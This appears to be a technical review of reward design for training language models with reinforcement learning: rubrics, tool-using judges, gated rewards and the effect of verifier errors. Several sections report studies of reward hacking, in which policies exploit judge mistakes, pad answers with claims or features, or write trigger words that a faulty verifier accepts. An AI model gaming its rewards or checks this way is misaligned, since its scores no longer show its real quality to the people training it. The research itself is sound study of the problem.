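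When a model's answer disagrees with an expert's key, the expert has to redo the calculation and find the step where the two solutions diverge, because neither the expert's credentials nor the model's track record can settle which is right. If the developer replaces the key with the model's answer without this check, training will reward the model for agreeing with itself. Even when a model calculates better than they do, experts still decide what the question means, which convention applies and what a patient needs from an answer.

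### From a rubric to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned rubrics into training rewards for medicine and science. Each prompt had its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria had a weight of 0.9, and an answer met one by avoiding the mistake it described.

A model judge reads the prompt and the answer and marks each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

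$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If a rubric's only criterion is that the answer matches a key, it gives the ordinary verifiable reward. The next table applies the formula to an invented rubric for responses to someone who reports an hour of chest pain.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 1.0 | unmet | met |
| Mentions breathlessness and sweating as warning signs | 0.7 | met | unmet |
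| Explains which tests a hospital may run | 0.3 | met | unmet |
| Avoids advising the user to wait and see | 0.9 | met | met |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Answer A omits the most important instruction, yet it ties with answer B because each earns 1.9 of the 2.9 available points (0.66). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy can exploit this by meeting easier criteria to make up for missing a critical one. One remedy is to group criteria that must all be met. If the first and last criteria share a weight of 1.9 that an answer earns only by meeting both, answer A drops to 0.34 and answer B stays at 0.66.

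Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, but the separate verdicts make it easier to see why an answer got its score. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

### Rubrics with and without a reference answer

Writing thousands of rubrics takes a lot of expert time, so Gunjal and colleagues mostly had language models write them. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The rubric rows below all use the single 1-to-10 rating.

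| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer to work from | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer but no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with neither | 23.9% |

Giving the model a reference answer improved its rubrics by 3.9 points, enough to match the human-written ones. Experts may therefore get more done by writing one good answer per prompt and letting a model turn it into criteria. Without that answer, the criteria depend on the model's own knowledge, so they may omit things a good reply should contain.

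These scores could be inflated, because Gunjal and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, to supply the training rewards and to grade the trained models. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would also have scored higher on the test.

### Wrong verdicts on sound criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured such mistakes by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. Both applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in their scores had to come from the judges.

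Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel members marked as unmet. The second column shows the share of each judge's verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers that wrongly marked a criterion as met.

| Training judge | Wrong credits before training, medicine | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
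|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel judged that about two thirds of what the policy had apparently just learned was wrong. This share rose in the same way for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept climbing.

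Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge marked a criterion as met when the answer met only some of its requirements. In another 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or had left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. The judges' instructions already said to mark a criterion as met only if the answer met every part, so repeating the instruction is unlikely to help much. Experts can remove some of the risk by writing one requirement per criterion.

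Several of these biases act at once in natural training runs, which makes it hard to tell when the policy began to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave judges known biases on purpose. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, starting after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A short trial run could therefore end before the policy starts to exploit a bias.

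### Criteria that nobody wrote

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this using the policy trained on medical prompts with the strong judge. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

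The panel also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics provided little incentive to avoid this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require a check for false or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. An expert can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer might mislead.

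HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on things an answer should include. The policy trained under the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench even though the panel preferred the starting model's answers overall. A rising HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model gives better medical answers, including in the comparison of rubrics with and without reference answers.

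Mahmoud and colleagues did not rebalance the rubrics and train again, so the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the decline in quality is a correlation. They trained each setup only once, and no physicians compared the final answers. The panel's dislike of long answers may explain part of its preference, but not the additional false claims.

Two newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy doesn't train on a fixed rubric. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, with each new criterion getting half of the total weight. Its judge compares pairs of answers on each criterion instead of scoring each answer separately. On HealthBench, its policy beat one trained on prompt-specific rubrics. Neither method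 can penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts. At the same stage, experts can look for missing criteria by comparing pairs of complete answers without seeing the rubric. If they consistently prefer the answer with the lower rubric score, they can add a criterion for what they disliked about the other answer.

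## Combining checks with preference judgements

Many answers have to be both correct and well written. Running code can't show whether a patient will understand an explanation, and a reader who finds the explanation clear may miss a wrong dose. A developer can split the answer into properties, check each one by the most reliable method available, and use preference judgements only for properties that can't be checked another way.

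### Splitting one answer into properties

Suppose a parent asks how much of a liquid medicine to give a child who weighs 18 kg. A model writes this invented answer:

> The dose is 15 mg per kilogram, so your child needs 270 mg. The syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre, so each dose is 11.25 ml. The maximum is four doses in 24 hours.

| Property | Method | A fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Code calculates 15 × 18 ÷ 24 | A slipped decimal point, such as 112.5 ml |
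| Factual claims | A search compares the dose, strength and daily limit with current prescribing information | An outdated dose per kilogram |
| Suitability | A model judge applies an expert's rubric | No warning about other medicines with the same ingredient |
| Clarity | A rater compares two answers that passed the other checks | Instructions in a confusing order |

The code accepts 11.25 ml even if the correct dose is 10 mg per kilogram, because it tests only whether the result follows from the numbers in the answer. The search checks the dose per kilogram itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a claimed dosage as an example of a fact that a judge may have to look up, since the current figure may be missing from both the prompt and the judge's own knowledge. Before either check, a model usually has to pick the numbers and claims out of the text, and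 it can pick the wrong ones.

The rater now has much less to judge. Answers with a detected dosing error never reach the rater, so good prose can't compensate for the error. The rater should still be able to report errors that the earlier checks missed.

### A judge that chooses its tools

Nobody can plan this split by hand for every prompt. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a language model choose the checks. Their system compares two answers in three steps:

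1. A model answers set questions about each answer, such as whether running code would help, and the system selects tools accordingly. If no tool suits either answer, the system uses the verdict of an ordinary model judge. If a tool suits only one of them, the system does this half the time.
2. The selected tools run. The fact checker searches the web for each claim, as SAFE does, but keeps irrelevant claims. The code tool runs programs and can write new tests for them. The mathematics tool uses code to check calculations.
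3. A model reads the prompt, both answers and the tools' findings, then picks the better answer.

To test the system, Findeis and colleagues needed pairs in which one answer was known to be better. State-of-the-art judges already scored close to 100% on parts of the existing benchmarks, so the researchers built harder sets. For long factual answers, GPT-4o-mini wrote two responses to each of 100 prompts, and they inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one response from each pair. For code, they paired a correct solution to each of 310 competition problems from APPS with a failed attempt by GPT-4. For mathematics, they paired the reference solutions to 116 GSM8K problems with GPT-4o's wrong answers. They also used 483 problems from RewardMATH, an existing benchmark.

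Three people also judged the factual pairs. When they chose a winner, they picked the more accurate answer 76.8% of the time on average, but they called 18% of the pairs ties. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowers their accuracy to about 72%.

The table shows how often model judges picked the correct answer. The detailed prompt, from the ArenaHard benchmark, has the judge write its own answer before comparing the two candidate answers.

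| Pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition code | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition code | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

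On factual answers, the detailed prompt alone raised the score by 15 points. Adding tools raised it by two more, or two pairs out of 100 on this test. A developer should therefore try a better prompt before building a fact-checking system.

Tools helped most with code, but the test exaggerates the gain because every judge did worse than chance without tools. GPT-4 had written all the wrong programs and none of the correct ones, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured code that resembled their own. Running the programs largely overcame this bias.

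In mathematics, tools helped on RewardMATH, but the judges with tools scored only about 56% on the GSM8K pairs. GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better than all of them on those pairs.

The system also has to avoid lowering accuracy on tasks where its tools don't help. On 1,554 pairs about general chat and safety, accuracy fell by at most about two points, partly because the system fell back on the ordinary judge for 74% of them. The researchers examined 30 of the mistakes it made after using a tool, and in nine it had picked the wrong tool. It sometimes fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate reply over the refusal. The largest drop in accuracy, up to nine points, came on simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%.

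GPT-4o with access to code and web search, but without the three steps, did no better as a judge than GPT-4o alone. With the detailed prompt, it also often gave its verdict in a format that the researchers' program could not read.

An earlier system, Themis, is a reward model that Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, trained to call tools such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine before giving a score. On their own test set, average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.3%, although it fell from 72.4% to 64.9% on questions that needed a Google search. Findeis and colleagues found that Themis did no better than chance on four of their datasets. Its code tool needs unit tests that ordinary answer pairs don't include, but Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may also have been at fault.

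Developers can also train a judge to use tools instead of prompting it through fixed steps. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge trained with reinforcement learning to write and run code. It beat judges that reason only in text by up to 7.7% on comparisons between two answers.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may need less guidance to use tools well. In November 2026, You et al. compared five judges that gather evidence or run explicit checks, and found uneven gains across three benchmarks. The benchmarks mainly test agreement with preferences, so they may not show how well a judge finds the evidence it needs.

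### Adding scores or setting a gate

A judge that returns one verdict doesn't reveal how much accuracy it gave up for clarity. With separate scores, the developer sets the exchange rate. The simplest rule is a weighted sum of correctness *c* and style *s*:

$$r = wc+(1-w)s$$

A gate multiplies this sum by *c*, so a wrong answer gets a reward of zero. The table weights correctness at 0.3 and style at 0.7.

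| Answer | Correctness | Style | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Dull but correct | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Under the weighted sum, training favours the polished wrong answer. Raising *w* above 0.41 puts the correct answer ahead in this example, and any *w* above 0.5 puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. But a weighted sum still rewards polish among wrong answers, so if all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong, the policy learns to write like the most polished one. With a gate, all eight get zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

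A gate is too harsh when the check rejects many correct answers. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to match by rule. The Math-Verify library accepted only 38.6% of the correct responses, and the simplest checker in the VERL training software accepted 10.1%, so a gate built on either would give most of these correct responses zero reward.

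Using several gates makes this worse. If the arithmetic, source and suitability checks each accept 90% of good answers, and their errors are independent, only 73% of good answers pass all three. Penalties should also reflect severity, so a wrong dose should count more heavily than one wrong date in a long history answer. A developer can reserve the gate for errors that make an answer dangerous or useless, and deduct points for the rest.

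### Ranking answers on each side of the gate

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, keeps the gate but adds a reward model to rank accepted and rejected answers separately. In its tighter setting, answers the rule rejects get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and those it accepts get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model's scores determine where each answer falls within its range. The table shows an invented group of five answers.

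| Answer | Rule | Reward model's score | HERO reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rejected | 2 | −0.05 | −0.91 |
| B | rejected | 5 | 0.00 | −0.81 |
| C | rejected | 8 | 0.05 | −0.71 |
| D | accepted | 3 | 0.95 | +1.12 |
| E | accepted | 6 | 1.05 | +1.32 |

Answer C has the highest score from the reward model, but its combined reward is well below D's. The narrow ranges give much less protection when the rule rejects the whole group. If the group contained only A, B and C, GRPO would divide their small differences by an equally small standard deviation, and the advantages would be −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The reward model alone would determine what the policy learns. This helps if C is a correct answer that the rule wrongly rejected, and hurts if C only looks good.

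Tao and colleagues found that training on a reward model alone can fail badly. They trained a policy this way on problems with hard-to-check answers. The average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 was about 75% at step 50 and then collapsed.

HERO also gives more weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely. Developers using GRPO should apply this weight to the advantages, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged.

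The next table compares reward schemes for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The middle column shows the average score across four benchmarks, and the last column shows the score on 250 problems that rule-based checkers handle badly.

| Training reward | Easy-to-check benchmarks | Hard-to-check benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Rule only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
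| Weighted sum, 10% rule | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Weighted sum, 50% rule | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Weighted sum, 90% rule | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

No weighted sum did much better than the rule alone. HERO without the extra weight on varied problems scored 60.8% and 69.4%, so most of its lead came from ranking answers within the two groups. Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones, which makes sense if many of the rejected answers were correct or nearly correct. A reward model ten times as large brought no clear improvement.

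HERO led on the easy-to-check benchmarks with both starting models and all three training sets that Tao and colleagues tried. Its large lead on the hard-to-check benchmark is less consistent. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on problems with hard-to-check answers, HERO scored 59.0%, slightly below the 59.2% for the reward model alone. With the other starting model and the easily checked problems, HERO scored 28.4%, below the 31.6% for the rule alone.

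When the correctness check is weak, adding its score to the preference score can still be better than using it as a gate. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge each sentence of an answer, first against the supplied documents and then for truth. The model was poor at finding wrong sentences, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.34. A gate based on its judgements would have blocked many good answers and let many bad ones through.

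Ma and colleagues instead added each sentence's correctness score to a preference score for the whole answer. They tested the trained policies on 94 difficult search-engine queries, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

| Training reward | Average share of correct sentences | Fully correct answers | Wins and losses against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 88.8% | 48 | |
| Preference only | 86.7% | 53 | 34 wins, 28 losses |
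| Correctness only | 88.8% | 50 | 33 wins, 27 losses |
| Both | 91.6% | 59 | 43 wins, 20 losses |

Preference alone produced more fully correct answers but a lower share of correct sentences, so the answers that still contained errors probably got worse. The combined reward did best in every column, and on all three measures in a second set of 100 questions. Both tests are small, and no person marked the trained models' answers.

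### Turning comments into yes-or-no questions

Written comments often record why someone preferred an answer, which a vote alone doesn't. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turned such comments into separate yes-or-no labels. The researchers started with about 40,000 prompts, each with two answers and up to three human comments per answer. A language model extracted principles from the comments, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "includes inline comments: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if all the annotators had made a similar point, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. In a check of 126 examples, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted label 88.9% of the time.

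Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle. The reward is the difference between the model's log-probabilities for "yes" and "no". They used it to train Qwen3-32B, whose score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of general requests, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training with a Bradley-Terry reward model raised it to only 47.5%. The principles may not explain the whole gap, because the new reward model generated written reasoning before each verdict and the Bradley-Terry model did not.

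The yes-or-no reward here is a model's prediction, even though it has the same form as a verifiable reward. The reward model marks an answer as accurate without anyone running a test or opening a source. On a benchmark of specific principles, the Bradley-Terry model picked the more accurate answer 91.5% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the reasoning model used to train Qwen3-32B. In the medicine example, this method works for judging clarity and perhaps suitability, but the dose still has to be checked with code and a source.

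### Checks that can refute but not confirm

Some checks, such as well-made tests of a program, are reliable only when they reject an answer. Similarly, prescribing information that gives a different dose refutes the model's answer, but a search that finds nothing doesn't show whether the answer is right. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this one-sided verifiability in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, and measured it on answers from Qwen3-4B before training.

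| Problems | Check | Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and constraint rules | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | A model looks for errors | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The TACO tests catch most wrong programs, yet nearly two thirds of the programs they accept are wrong. The two percentages imply that only about 6% of the programs were correct, so out of 1,000 programs, about 62 correct ones pass along with 113 wrong ones. A developer who used preference judgements to choose among the accepted programs would mostly be comparing the style of wrong programs.

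The first three checks never reject a correct answer in this analysis, because each tests a condition that every correct answer must satisfy. Of the answers rejected by the model that looks for errors, 95.8% were wrong. Developers can't assume that rejections will be this reliable for other tasks. The audit of SWE-Gym found that many tests for real software require details that are missing from the task description. A method that treats every rejection as correct would then train the policy to avoid correct solutions.

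Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, learns only from rejections. It lowers the probability of rejected answers and never directly raises that of accepted ones, which gain only because the probabilities have to add up to one. Two safeguards limit the push. The first weakens it as a rejected answer becomes less likely than it was under a reference model. If ρ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the strength in the simplest setting is

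$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}$$

This is 1 when the answer's probability has not changed and 0.18 when it has fallen to a tenth of its original value. The second safeguard multiplies the push by the share of the group that the check accepted. In a group of 16 with four accepted answers, the method pushes down the other 12 at a quarter of full strength. If the check rejects all 16, the method does nothing, because there is no accepted answer to indicate where the lost probability should go.

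After training with NOPO, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9% of problems across five benchmarks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. The ranking of the three depends heavily on the number of attempts, as the CodeContests results show.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
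| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO concentrates the policy on fewer solutions, which helps on the first attempt but leaves less variety for later ones. GRPO was much better for a user who sees a single answer, even though about a fifth of the programs its tests accepted before training were wrong. NOPO does better only when the model can try many times and someone can pick out the correct program.

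## What verifier errors do to training

Training on the leaky CodeContests tests still improved a model's first attempts, but training on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's step scores left another model repeating one empty sentence. Both signals contained errors, but only the step scores had an error that the model could learn to trigger every time. Whether such an error exists predicts the outcome of training better than the error rate does.

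### The learning signal under random errors

The simplest case is a verifier whose errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance and every correct answer the same chance of rejection. On average, a correct answer earns 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate. The difference between them is

$$J = 1-\text{false positive rate}-\text{false negative rate}$$

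Youden's index is the rate at which a verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so any reward that correct and wrong answers share cancels out, and only this difference trains the policy.

Of the two MATH-500 checkers that Cai and colleagues measured, the rule-based one has J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896, and the model judge has J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502.

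GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. When half of the policy's answers are correct, the judge accepts 58.7% of all the answers, so σ is 0.492 and the gap is 1.02. The table gives the gap for large groups.

| Checker | J | Gap when 50% of answers are correct | Gap when 10% are correct |
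|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Rule-based | 0.896 | 1.80 | 3.14 |
| Model judge | 0.502 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The judge gives about half the signal a perfect judge would on medium problems, but less than a third on hard ones. When nearly every answer is wrong, most of the answers the judge accepts are false positives, which obscure the signal from the few correct ones.

### Learning, drift and decline

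Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for the share of wrong answers, *w*, to a single problem:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers grows or shrinks. When J is positive, the share shrinks. When J is zero, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and the policy changes only by chance. When J is negative, wrong answers earn more reward than correct ones and come to dominate. Rad and colleagues injected random errors into the tests for a Python task, and accuracy during training did change direction at J = 0.

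As long as J stays positive, the equation predicts that errors can slow learning considerably but don't change its final result. Late in training, doubling the training time cuts the share of wrong answers to a quarter if there are no false negatives, but only to half if there are any, because random rejections of correct answers then cause most of the variation in reward.

The prediction assumes that correctness is the only feature of an answer that affects the verifier's errors. It also assumes that the policy sometimes produces a correct answer, since training cannot reinforce one that never appears. Finally, training must continue for long enough, and nothing else may limit the policy's improvement.

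A drift penalty does hold it back. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the share of correct answers, *c*, at which training with the penalty settles:

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{c_0}{1-c_0}\,e^{J/(\beta\sigma)}$$

The penalty noticeably lowers the final share of correct answers only when it is strong. If the policy starts with 20% correct answers (*c*₀ = 0.2) and the penalty is very strong (β = 1), training settles at 68% with a perfect checker, 60% with the rule-based one and 41% with the judge. With β at 0.1, all three end above 99%.

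Real training also stops after a fixed budget. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered the scores of El Mansouri and colleagues' models by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length and a drift penalty but no clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Adding clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the training setup caused part of the drop.

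Extra computing does not make up for a noisy verifier. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) added random errors to the rewards for GSM8K word problems and sampled more and more answers per problem. The gap in accuracy persisted, and each increase in computing helped much less than the one before.

### False positives or false negatives

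Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether random false positives or random false negatives do more harm. In Rad and colleagues' coding task, accuracy was 20.8% under clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it was 16.0% for a mix with more false negatives and 14.6% for a mix with more false positives. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found instead that false negatives lowered accuracy faster on GSM8K.

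The formula for the gap suggests that both results could be right. If one verifier accepts half of all wrong answers and another rejects half of all correct ones, J is 0.5 for both. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, the gap is 1.01 with the false positives and 2.29 with the false negatives. On a problem that it solves 90% of the time, the two values swap. False positives should do more damage on hard problems and false negatives on easy ones. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it ignores the small groups that developers use in practice.

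Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the false negative and false positive rates in a coding task and found no consistent pattern in which error did more harm. The best test reward was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with those rates swapped. When the lower rate was 15% instead of 5%, the order reversed, with 0.860 for 50% false negatives and 0.886 for 50% false positives. They used one random seed and concluded that the results do not establish a general preference for precision over recall.

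### Flipping the reward on 40% of questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the best-known case of tolerance to reward errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a randomly chosen 40% of the problems, they reversed the reward for every answer, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed.

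J is −1 on the reversed problems and +1 on the others. With 40% of the rewards reversed, it averages 0.2, so the theory predicts slow learning. At 50% the average is zero, and the model learned nothing useful. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where J averages 0.4. The index doesn't account for whatever made the Qwen model more robust.

Plesner and colleagues found that reversing individual answers did more harm than reversing whole groups. Reversing every answer in up to 15% of groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's normalisation may explain this. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing all of them leaves the rewards equal and has no effect. Reversing only one gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, and the policy learns to avoid a correct solution. Lv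 and colleagues believed that reversing single answers would do even less harm than reversing whole questions, but they used PPO, which does not rescale rewards within a group.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but if the verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to write that word. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers with both kinds of error for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could calculate every correct answer, so they knew the true accuracy throughout. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly.

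| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a common opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
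| Accepts any answer with a word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 3.4 points, while accepting every answer with the programming word lowered it by 85. Because that word normally appears in code-like text, the policy began to write such text and make up the output, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. When answers with the opening word were accepted, the policy kept its usual working and changed only how it started, so accuracy stalled instead of collapsing.

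Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the true advantage of all answers that contain the trigger. The result is positive if these answers are better than average. They then repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. Four of the runs with the OLMo model showed the pattern.

| Share of answers with the phrase before training | Average true advantage | Final accuracy |
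|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Rewarding a common phrase that tended to appear in poor answers ruined the model. A rarer phrase of the same kind faded away, because correct answers without it also earned the reward. Phrases that tended to appear in good answers spread with those answers, until nearly every answer earned a reward and learning stalled.

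The developer would not have seen the problem by measuring J early in training. If a phrase appears in 12.8% of answers, the false positive rate starts near 13% and J near 0.87, almost the same as for the rule-based checker on MATH-500. The policy then raises the false positive rate. A verifier with a lower starting rate can still produce a worse model. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, it accepted fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides, but the final models were worse, apparently because training pushed every estimate in one direction.

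To exploit a verifier's fault, the policy must also be able to produce the trigger, and the trigger must earn a reward reliably. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming word during training, so it learned as if the verifier had no fault. The base models did not exploit the word when it earned a reward only half the time.

Verifier errors can let reward rise while correctness falls. Suppose a verifier with no false negatives accepts 50% of a policy's answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 60%, but three tenths of those are wrong. The reward has risen by ten percentage points, while correctness has fallen to 42%. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that, for any such verifier, correctness falls once the growing share of wrong answers among those accepted outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.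 They also find a feedback loop in which accepted errors contribute more to the next update as they become more common.

### The same pattern in a less artificial task

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. An explanation names the features of the request that determined the decision, such as the user's role. The rules cover only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered and score each explanation against them.

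One of their faulty verifiers tested only whether the named features were enough to fix the decision, so an explanation that named nearly every feature always passed. By the end of training, one explanation named eight features when only three mattered. The verifier's score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. The extra features are like the filler in long factual answers, except that here they can be measured against a known truth.

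Another verifier checked only the final decision. The model nearly always got this right, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps, and its explanations stayed about as good as before. Random mistakes in reading which features the model had named weakened the training signal but did not lead the model to pad its explanations.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these patterns before the main training runs. They gave each verifier pairs of prepared explanations, counted how often it ranked the worse one higher, and noted whether it scored too high or too low on average. They also ran a short pilot to see how often the reward reached its maximum. The patterns recurred in replications with other models and settings, but the size of the damage differed. A developer could use such a test to choose between verifiers, but not to predict how many points would be lost.

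### Errors that the policy cannot exploit

Some errors follow a fixed rule but offer the policy no shortcut. The format-based false negatives in the table above had almost no effect on the final result, because the models learned to write their answers differently. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Models can adapt this way only if the verifier still accepts correct answers in some form. If it rejects every answer in a subject, the policy learns nothing about that subject.

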